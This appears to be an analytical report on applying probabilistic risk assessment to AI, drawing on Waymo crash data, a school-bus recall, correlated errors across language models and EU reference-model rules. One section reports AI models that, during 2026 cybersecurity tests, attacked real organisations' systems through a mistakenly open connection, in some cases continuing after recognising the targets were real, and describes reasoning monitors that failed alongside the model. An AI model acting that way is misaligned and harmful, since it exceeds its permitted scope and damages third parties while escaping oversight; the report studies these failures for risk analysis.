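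The crash rates for Waymo and human drivers must also count the same thing. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would overstate its risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

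Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside to be hurt. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that nearly half of their miles in California are empty. This probably explains only a little of the reduction in injuries, because the airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not it has passengers, and the airbag comparison gives nearly the same ratio as the injury comparison.

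### Results by type of crash

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, written by its own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types to see where the reduction came from. The table compares their results for injury crashes, as summarised by Human Progress, with Waymo's data to June 2026.

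| Type of injury crash | Reduction over 56.7 million miles | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclist | 82% | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 82% | 82% |
| Side impact between vehicles | 74% | 82% |
| Rear-end | – | 48% |

The reductions changed little as the mileage grew almost fivefold, although the second column includes the miles in the first. Rear-end crashes fell least, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

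Self-driving cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the count is so small. If crashes occur independently, its 95% range is about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for US car insurers, made an independent check using crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes qualified. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo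 for the mileage, but two teams using different methods both found a large overall reduction.

### From one city to the next

The reductions vary widely between cities. The next table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes to June 2026. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts (about 52, 55, 58, 11 and 7) but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| City | Million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Relative risk | 95% range |
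|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.22–0.38 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 | 0.26–0.45 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.05–0.26 |

San Francisco's relative risk is lower than that of Phoenix or Los Angeles by more than chance can plausibly explain. Austin and Atlanta have had too few crashes to distinguish their relative risks from San Francisco's, or to distinguish them clearly from Phoenix's.

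Waymo's own rate varies much less than the ratio. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five cities, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71, so most of the variation in the ratio comes from the human drivers. Among these cities, Waymo's absolute risk in one is therefore a better guide to its risk in another than its relative risk is. An analyst using San Francisco's data to predict Waymo's injury crashes in Los Angeles would have predicted 17 from the relative risk of 0.10 and 45 from the absolute rate of 0.67. The actual number was about 58.

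This is the reverse of the usual assumption in medicine, which is that the ratio carries over. One explanation is that replacing the driver changes nearly every accident sequence instead of removing a fixed fraction of the existing risk. Waymo's remaining crashes have different causes from most human ones, and they need not become more common where people drive badly. The airbag rates follow the same pattern, ranging from 0.23 to 0.32 for Waymo and from 1.23 to 2.77 for human drivers. But none of the five cities gets much snow, and the absolute rate might not carry over to a city with hard winters.

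San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's injury data, but the IIHS ranked the cities differently. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The two results don't contradict each other, because the IIHS counted less serious crashes, covered earlier years and had few crashes per city (64 in total). Anyone applying one city's ratio elsewhere would still have to decide first which kind of crash matters.

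*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies the transfer problem for insurers, who have to set a price for a new city before the cars have driven there. Jang used 648 crashes of any severity, reported between June 2025 and April 2026, to estimate rates of 2.90 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 6.98 in San Francisco, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin. When Jang predicted one city's rate from the other three, a single pooled rate did badly, and models that let each city have its own rate did much better.

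Part of this difference between cities may come from how the mileage was estimated. Jang had no mileage figures by city for the exact period, so he split the total according to each city's share of all miles driven up to December 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%, but it rose to about 11% in the first half of 2026 because the service there was growing quickly. With the 2026 shares, the four rates would range only from about 4.5 to 7.0.

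The method is still useful. Insurers estimate a city's rate by averaging its own rate with the overall rate, using a "credibility weight" for the city's own rate, much like the discounted priors described earlier. Phoenix's own rate is 2.90 crashes per million miles, the overall average is 5.59, and Phoenix's weight is 0.455, so its estimate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.4. Jang also tried to make each city borrow more from cities with similar roads and pedestrian traffic. He could not show with four cities that this improved the predictions, and his simulations suggest that he would need about twelve. His forecast for Boston, which he rates as most similar to San Francisco, is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.14 to 8.3. The central figure is hard to believe because it is less than a fifth of San Francisco's rate.

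Waymo claims consistent performance as it expands. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company citing Atlanta, where the reduction had become statistically significant. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but publishes comparisons for five. It leaves out new cities until its cars have driven enough miles there, which is statistically sensible but means the data arrive long after the decision to launch.

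A result for Waymo is even weaker evidence about another company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that the driverless cars of Cruise, a former competitor, had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's, although each company had driven only about a million miles or less.

### From one software version to the next

Waymo doesn't publish crash rates by software version. It pools all driverless miles because, it says, smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare. It evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. Only about 35% of the miles in its four oldest cities date from the first half of 2026, so the pooled ratio partly describes software that Waymo no longer uses.

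Jang estimated an effect for each of three versions, and the most widely used one appeared much more dangerous than the others. However, he did not know how many miles each version had driven, and a version that drove most of the miles would have most of the crashes even if it was no more dangerous than the others.

Successive editions of the data offer a rough substitute. Waymo's injury-crash rate in Phoenix up to December 2025 was 0.58 per million miles, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The June 2026 figures imply about 12 more injury crashes over the following 23.5 million miles, a rate of 0.5. The 95% range for the newer rate is 0.26 to 0.89, so it could be appreciably lower or higher than the earlier rate.

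A serious decline in safety shows up fairly quickly in a large fleet. Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month and would expect about 11 injury crashes in that distance. An update that doubled the risk would probably be noticeable within a month or so. An update that raised the risk by a quarter would add only about three crashes that month, too few to distinguish from chance.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

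In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of three gives about the same figure for a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, since 3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million ≈ 273 million. No company was near that distance then. In 2024, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen wrote that robotaxi companies still claimed only one to three million miles each.

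Waymo's total must have passed 275 million miles soon after June 2026, since the fleet adds about 50 million a quarter. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The calculation counts this death regardless of fault, which raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher human rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, at which the required distance would be about 350 million miles.

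These human rates also include freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The calculation also treats the fleet as a single unchanging driver, which it has not been.

### The school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta passed such a bus. After hearing of this, the Austin school district reviewed video from cameras on its own buses and found more cases. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had reported none of them (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

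The district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and in December issued a software recall for more than 3,000 vehicles. When announcing the recall, its chief safety officer also said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

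Both the ratio and the defect were real. Waymo stated that none of the violations had caused a collision, so they could not appear in a count of injury crashes. In PRA terms, a safeguard failed each time a car illegally passed a bus, but no child was in the car's path. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child (an invented figure), those 32 violations would cause 0.03 injuries on average. That would not visibly change Waymo's injury total, even if its cars were far worse than people at stopping for school buses.

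The software update did not end the problem. One violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. After the car stopped, a remote assistant in Michigan was prompted to say whether the bus had active signals and wrongly answered "No". Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles in all passed that bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had been adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo declared the fix complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March. That period included the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

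Waymo also claims to be better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since people pass stopped buses too. Checking this would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands a week.

The defect carried over from Atlanta to Austin much more reliably than any crash ratio did, because cars in both cities ran the same software. A company that learns of a specific failure in one deployment should therefore check the others for it immediately, without waiting for their overall rates to differ.

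### What a net ratio can hide

A year before the recall, Koopman and Widen (2024) used school buses in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* to argue against relying on a single ratio. They imagined that self-driving cars halved road deaths, but that every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubted that the public would accept this. They argued more generally that a net reduction in harm can hide a transfer of risk to people who were safer before, and that vulnerable groups such as pedestrians, children and road workers deserve particular attention.

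They describe a second problem, which they call a risk subsidy. New cars have automatic emergency braking, and many older cars don't. A poor computer driver in a new car could therefore be safer than the average human in an older one, even though a human in the same new car would be safer still.

The usual reply is that total harm still falls. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and David Groves, who argued in 2017 that deploying cars even 10% safer than human drivers could be justified, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. Waymo's figures put the improvement far above 10%, with about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

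Waymo's data also answer part of the objection. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so risk has not shifted onto any of those groups as a whole. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Better equipment therefore explains little of the difference, though Waymo had only two injury claims in that comparison.

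The total can still hide a higher risk to a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 1% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, about 10 in 1,024, and Waymo's cars triple that group's risk. Even if the resulting 30 crashes were added to the 183 already recorded, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. The published categories would not reveal a higher risk to children near school buses, for example, because those children are counted with all other pedestrians.

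The reply is a persuasive argument for allowing the cars, but a poor reason to tolerate a defect that the company could fix while the rest of the fleet keeps driving, since fixing it would reduce total harm further. Koopman and Widen also warn that a faulty update or a citywide power cut could cause many severe crashes at once, because every car has the same computer driver. An excellent past record is weak evidence about the risk of such an event.

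### Deployments without a mileage count

Crash counts don't show which fleet is safer unless the mileage of each is also known. The IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles, but it had mileage figures only for Waymo, so it could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox.

Most AI incident databases don't record how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to account for this with self-driving cars by dividing incidents by miles driven in California. The raw count rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, which the paper compares, with caveats, to about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The incidents included near misses and came from several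 jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California. The human figure also counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which makes human drivers look safer than they are in this comparison.

Without any measure of use, analysts can still compare the mix of failures, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for crash types, but the mix doesn't show how often each type occurs per mile. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, even though Waymo's cars have about half as many of them per mile. Their share is higher because other injury crashes fell much further.

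A company with two customer-support agents could avoid these problems by logging use from the first day, in units suited to each harm. It would count database writes for corrupted records, and malicious instructions received for obedience to such instructions. Similarly, school-bus encounters would be a better unit than miles for the Austin violations. The company would need separate counts for each model version and set of permissions, because it couldn't reconstruct them later from a total. It could also measure how often its human staff corrupt records in the same kind of work, using the same definition of an error.

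Counts of completed harm would still miss violations that happened to hurt nobody. Austin found those violations only because its buses had cameras that didn't depend on Waymo or on a driver noticing them. Similarly, someone outside the team that runs the support agents could check a random sample of the agents' writes, including ones that caused no complaint.

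## Incident reports and failures that deployments share

Waymo's school-bus defect appeared in Atlanta and Austin because the cars in both cities ran the same software. When two deployments have more in common, a company can reuse more of one assessment for the other, but a single fault is also more likely to make both fail. A PRA of one deployment estimates how often it fails but doesn't show how many others will fail at the same time.

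### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure adds one number, β (beta), to an ordinary PRA. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partners.

Suppose deployment A has two automatic permission checks, and each fails with probability 0.05. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Now suppose β is 0.1, perhaps because both checks read the same list of protected tables and the list is sometimes out of date. The shared cause then has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each check also fails on its own with probability 0.045. The probability that both fail is about

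0.005 + 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.007,

nearly three times the figure for independent checks.

A third check of the same kind would lower this only to about 0.0051, because adding identical checks cannot remove the 0.005. The company would gain more by giving one of the two checks its own list.

The result depends heavily on β, which a company with new safeguards will usually have to guess. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 raises the joint probability from about 0.003 to about 0.026. The model is also crude for larger groups. According to PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models*, it allows only two outcomes: one component fails alone, or the whole group fails together. More detailed models give separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three, and so on. They would suit a faulty update that reaches 300 of a company's 1,000 deployments before someone stops it.

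The NRC groups components by similarities in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. An AI company could compare its deployments in the same way, by model, written instructions, login service and any outside contractors. When one component turns out to be deficient, the NRC adjusts the common-cause probability for the redundant components in its group. Similarly, once the company learns that one of the two permission checks has failed, the probability that the other has failed too rises from 0.05 to 0.14 (0.007 ÷ 0.05).

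### A thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 deployments on one design, and each fails on average once in 1,000 years. The fleet averages one failure a year no matter how many of the failures share a cause, but shared causes make the pattern of failures very different.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average failures a year | Chance of any failure in a year | Failure of all 1,000 at once |
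|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | Practically never |
| 10% | 1 | 59% | Once in 10,000 years |
| All | 1 | 0.1% | Once in 1,000 years |

The average is a poor guide to the damage if the company can repair only so much at a time. A team that can restore ten customers' records a week would handle one failure a year, but it would need almost two years to recover from 1,000 at once.

Shared failures also make a good record weaker evidence of safety. If failures are independent, one year without a failure across a fleet of 1,000 deployments counts as 1,000 years of experience, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000 deployment-years. If every failure is shared, the same record counts as only one year, and the upper bound is 3 failures per year. A company with many similar agents could therefore become very confident in a baseline that it has hardly tested.

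### Whether a second model helps

Companies often hope to avoid shared failures by using models from different developers, for example by having one model check another's work. That works only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
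|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared developer. A company that buys two of the best models from different developers may therefore get less variety than it expects. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect, since good models will agree on the right answer even when the key marks it wrong.

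The same pattern appears in later models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right 75% of the time (an invented figure) and erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions.

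Models can share errors without sharing training, because some questions have one plausible wrong answer that any model that misses the question is likely to give. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Their wrong answers to some of these questions were scattered almost at random, but all 37 gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The cause of a shared error matters in a PRA mainly because it determines the remedy, and changing developers won't help if the cause is in the input.

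Kim's measure can't be used as a β because it leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and they give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. They then give the same wrong answer to 2.4% of all questions if their errors are independent, and to 12% if they always miss the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures this difference. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. The result is 0.07 if the errors are independent and 0.6 if the models always miss the same questions.

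Exam questions are quite different from an agent's harmful actions, but Kim and colleagues also tested a use closer to the support agents by having one model mark other models' answers. The marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted any mistake it would have made too. If deployment B used a second language model as the reviewer it lacks, the company should measure that reviewer's miss rate on errors made by B's own model rather than on errors in general.

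They also simulated hiring, with each employer picking a model at random and interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. All 20 employers may be right to reject a weak applicant, so not all of that gap is error. But the gap shows that applicants whom the models misjudge can get little protection from employers choosing their models separately.

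### The 2026 test breaches

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. The first disclosure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had reached the systems of three organisations. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers, had supplied the test environments. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in a single run of another Irregular test in January.

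OpenAI stated that Irregular notified it of a similar incident on 29 July. OpenAI's models also had unintended internet access, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. CTV News reported that Meta blamed a breach by one of its models on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Hadas Gold reported for CNN that Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed all four developers' cases were part of one issue.

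| Developer | Disclosed incidents | Tests by Irregular | Internet left open by mistake | Fictional target shared a real name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Yes | Yes | In at least one incident |
| OpenAI | At least 1 | Yes | Yes | In one test |
| Meta | 1 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Google | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four companies with separately trained models had the same kind of failure because they relied on the same contractor, much as a reactor's pumps can all fail if the cooling-water pipe they share breaks.

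The accounts differ on how much else the cases shared. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which its engineers chose a company name that turned out to be real. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and a name clash explains only one of them. If Anthropic is right, the common cause was the open connection, and withdrawing the one scenario would not have been enough to prevent all three.

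OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, doesn't belong in this group because the models involved broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Closing a connection that someone had left open would not have prevented it.

### One cause, different responses

In PRA terms, the open connection was the initiating event, and the next branch was whether the model would attack a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, stopped when it realised its target was real.

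In July, Anthropic found the third case somewhat reassuring because it involved the company's newest model. Its researchers later restarted the model from points within the same run, and it continued the attack in most of the repeats, so the original outcome may have been luck. A single incident is only one sample of how a model might behave, so it can't show that one model is safer than another.

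Analysts can estimate how often a model acts harmfully in a given situation by testing it repeatedly. Anthropic simulated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had faced, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' risk in this situation is therefore roughly 0.4 times that of Mythos 5, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation represents real conditions. An analyst would still need a separate estimate of how often a connection is open by mistake.

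Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By September it had concluded that the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. A PRA based on the July explanation would have included the faulty environment but left out much of the models' contribution.

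The follow-up also showed that safeguards can fail together. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or severe recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The same error that removed the model's own restraint would have caused the monitors to fail, so multiplying the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would badly understate the risk. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

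### Counting incidents

Incident reports are most useful for finding accident sequences that analysts have missed. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found failures with a different cause.

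A report can also show that a safeguard can fail. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names don't match real companies, but this time the check failed. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An analyst who had assumed that a victim would always raise the alarm would have to change that branch of the event tree.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of how often the failure could have happened. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. In August it found a seventh in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious, which makes 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither is the probability that a model with an open connection attacks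 a real system. Estimating that probability would require the number of runs in which the connection was open.

Irregular's own figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same problem. If the true figure were exactly 1 in 10,000, and only 1 simulation in 1,000 gave the model both an open connection and a reason to use it, the model would have attacked in 10% of those simulations.

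Unreported cases make counts even less reliable. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google didn't think it needed to disclose its incidents publicly, because they had not harmed the companies. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Three of these breaches were publicly known at the end of July, and at least nine by late September. The increase came entirely from disclosure, since Irregular had fixed the problem before the first announcement.

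How to count these nine cases depends on the question. For estimating how often a contractor leaves a connection open, they are closer to one event than to nine. Treating them as nine independent events would overstate both how frequent such errors are and how precise the estimate is. Each run does add some information about what models do once they have a connection.

Incident databases often blur this distinction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that compiles incidents from news coverage. The monitor has two entries for the Meta breach, both with the same date. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the other company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

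Anthropic's incidents also appear twice in the OECD's entries, as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) on 30 July and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) on 1 September. A fifth OECD entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases. A program that counted entries would find five incidents, although they shared one cause. The separate AI Incident Database handles the Meta case more carefully. Its page *Muse Spark 1.1* groups three reports into one incident and notes which details Meta had not confirmed.

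### Probabilities from news reports

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the OECD's collection into a probabilistic model. They used a small language model to identify the AI system, its purpose, the hazard, the people at risk and other features in each news item. They compared three such models on 100 items they had labelled by hand, and chose one partly for its precision. Their method also removes duplicate reports, and a person checks the result.

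The program calculates the probability linking two features by dividing the number of times they occur together by the number of times the first occurs. It treats legal categories similarly. In the paper's example, facial recognition falls into the European Union's "unacceptable" risk category with probability 0.333, "high" with 0.167, "limited" with 0.167 and "minimal" with 0.333. A rule then marks facial recognition for monitoring because its probability of being "unacceptable" exceeds 0.3.

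These numbers describe the news items, not the probability that a facial recognition system will harm someone. They could come from as few as six items, split 2, 1, 1 and 2. If the sample was that small, moving one item out of the "unacceptable" category would cancel the warning.

Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or insufficient set of news sources could compromise their results, and they suggest adding more sources and material from experts. That would improve the list of hazards, but the shares still could not be converted into rates without a count of how much the systems were used, just as the crash counts for Cruise and Zoox could not give rates without their mileage. The model is better suited to searching for hazards that have occurred alongside a given kind of system, which analysts could then add to their own event trees.

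News reports would be an equally poor source for β. Suppose one failure event in ten affects many deployments at once, and the press covers half of those but only one in twenty of the rest. Shared failures would then make up 53% of the reported events instead of 10%. Duplicate entries could lower the estimate by making one shared failure look like several separate ones. A company's own outage logs are a better source because they also record failures that affected only one deployment and never made the news.

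## Rules that let a new system rely on an assessed one

Some regulators already let a company rely on the assessment of an earlier, similar product. The European Union allows this for AI models, and the United States has allowed it for medical devices since 1976, long enough for researchers to study how it has worked. AI developers also assess new models by comparing them with older ones, under their own policies.

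### The European provision

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The chapter deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

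The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The signatory decides this separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for manipulation risk but not for cyberattack risk.

The reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report, unless the model was already on the market when the Code came out. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. This is assumed if the signatory developed the model, but for another company's model only if the signatory has everything it needs to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. Third, there must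 be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model has three conditions of its own. The next table sets them against what reuse of an assessment requires.

| Condition for the new model | What it helps to establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise | Both models have the same accident sequences | Sequences that nobody has thought of |
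| It scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases | Its capabilities are no greater | Abilities that the benchmarks don't measure |
| No known difference, for example in tools or safeguards, would materially raise the risk | The safeguards are equally strong | Differences that nobody has tested for |

The signatory must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference. This margin applies to the benchmark scores, the differences between the models and the signatory's knowledge of the reference. It doesn't apply to the first condition, which is odd because missing an accident sequence that exists only in the new system is so dangerous.

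The benchmark condition is very strict if read literally. Suppose two models are equally capable and a signatory runs five independent benchmarks on which ties are impossible. The new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each, so the chance that it scores higher on none of them is 1 in 32, and nearly every equally capable model would fail. In practice, the result will therefore depend on what the signatory regards as a negligible margin or a harmless increase, and Samwald and colleagues give no number for either.

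The chapter gives less attention to a model's use than to its abilities. It applies to models and not to the systems that companies build with them, although it calls for assessments to consider foreseeable software and computing resources. It also lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk. But a signatory could easily overlook the number of users in a comparison based on benchmarks, even though heavier use raises the yearly harm.

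### What the status removes

A similarly safe model does not escape assessment. The signatory still has to identify the model's risks, evaluate it, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. The status removes four other duties:

- having independent outside evaluators test the model before release
- giving outside evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards
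- updating the report to the AI Office every six months, if the model has the status for every systemic risk the signatory identified
- publishing a summary of that report

Three of these four duties let people outside the company and the AI Office check its work. These outsiders are the most likely to notice a difference that the company didn't know about, so the exemption weakens the third condition in the table. A better rule might let the company skip some of its own repeated tests but still require the outside ones. The existing exemption can make sense for a small model that falls well below its reference on every measure, because an outside evaluator would have little to find.

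If the reference loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference or do everything the new model was excused from. A reference is most likely to lose its status because someone has found a fault in it, and the new model may well share that fault. Six months is a long time in that case, given that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and its successor less than two months later.

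Other parts of the chapter reduce this problem. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory must restrict it, withdraw it, or add safeguards without waiting six months. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is also a listed reason to update a report. The six months are best understood as time to finish the missing work on a model that still appears safe.

### Old references and chains of comparisons

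The exception for models already on the market lets developers use a reference model that has never gone through the Code's assessment. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk category. All four came out before the Code, so their developers could use them as references if the other two conditions hold. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than these, so the exception mostly helps developers of smaller and cheaper models.

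Samwald and colleagues don't directly say whether model C can qualify by comparison with model B if B itself qualified by comparison with model A. Their rules suggest that it cannot, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and B skipped the outside evaluation. The rule on lost references supports this reading, since it describes the exempted parts as parts of the full assessment that remain to be done.

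A company could argue the opposite, because every covered model has to go through the full assessment before it reaches the market, and the exemption from outside evaluation is in the rules for that assessment. On this view, B has done everything the assessment required. The stricter reading seems better, since the chapter is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, but an explicit ban would remove the ambiguity.

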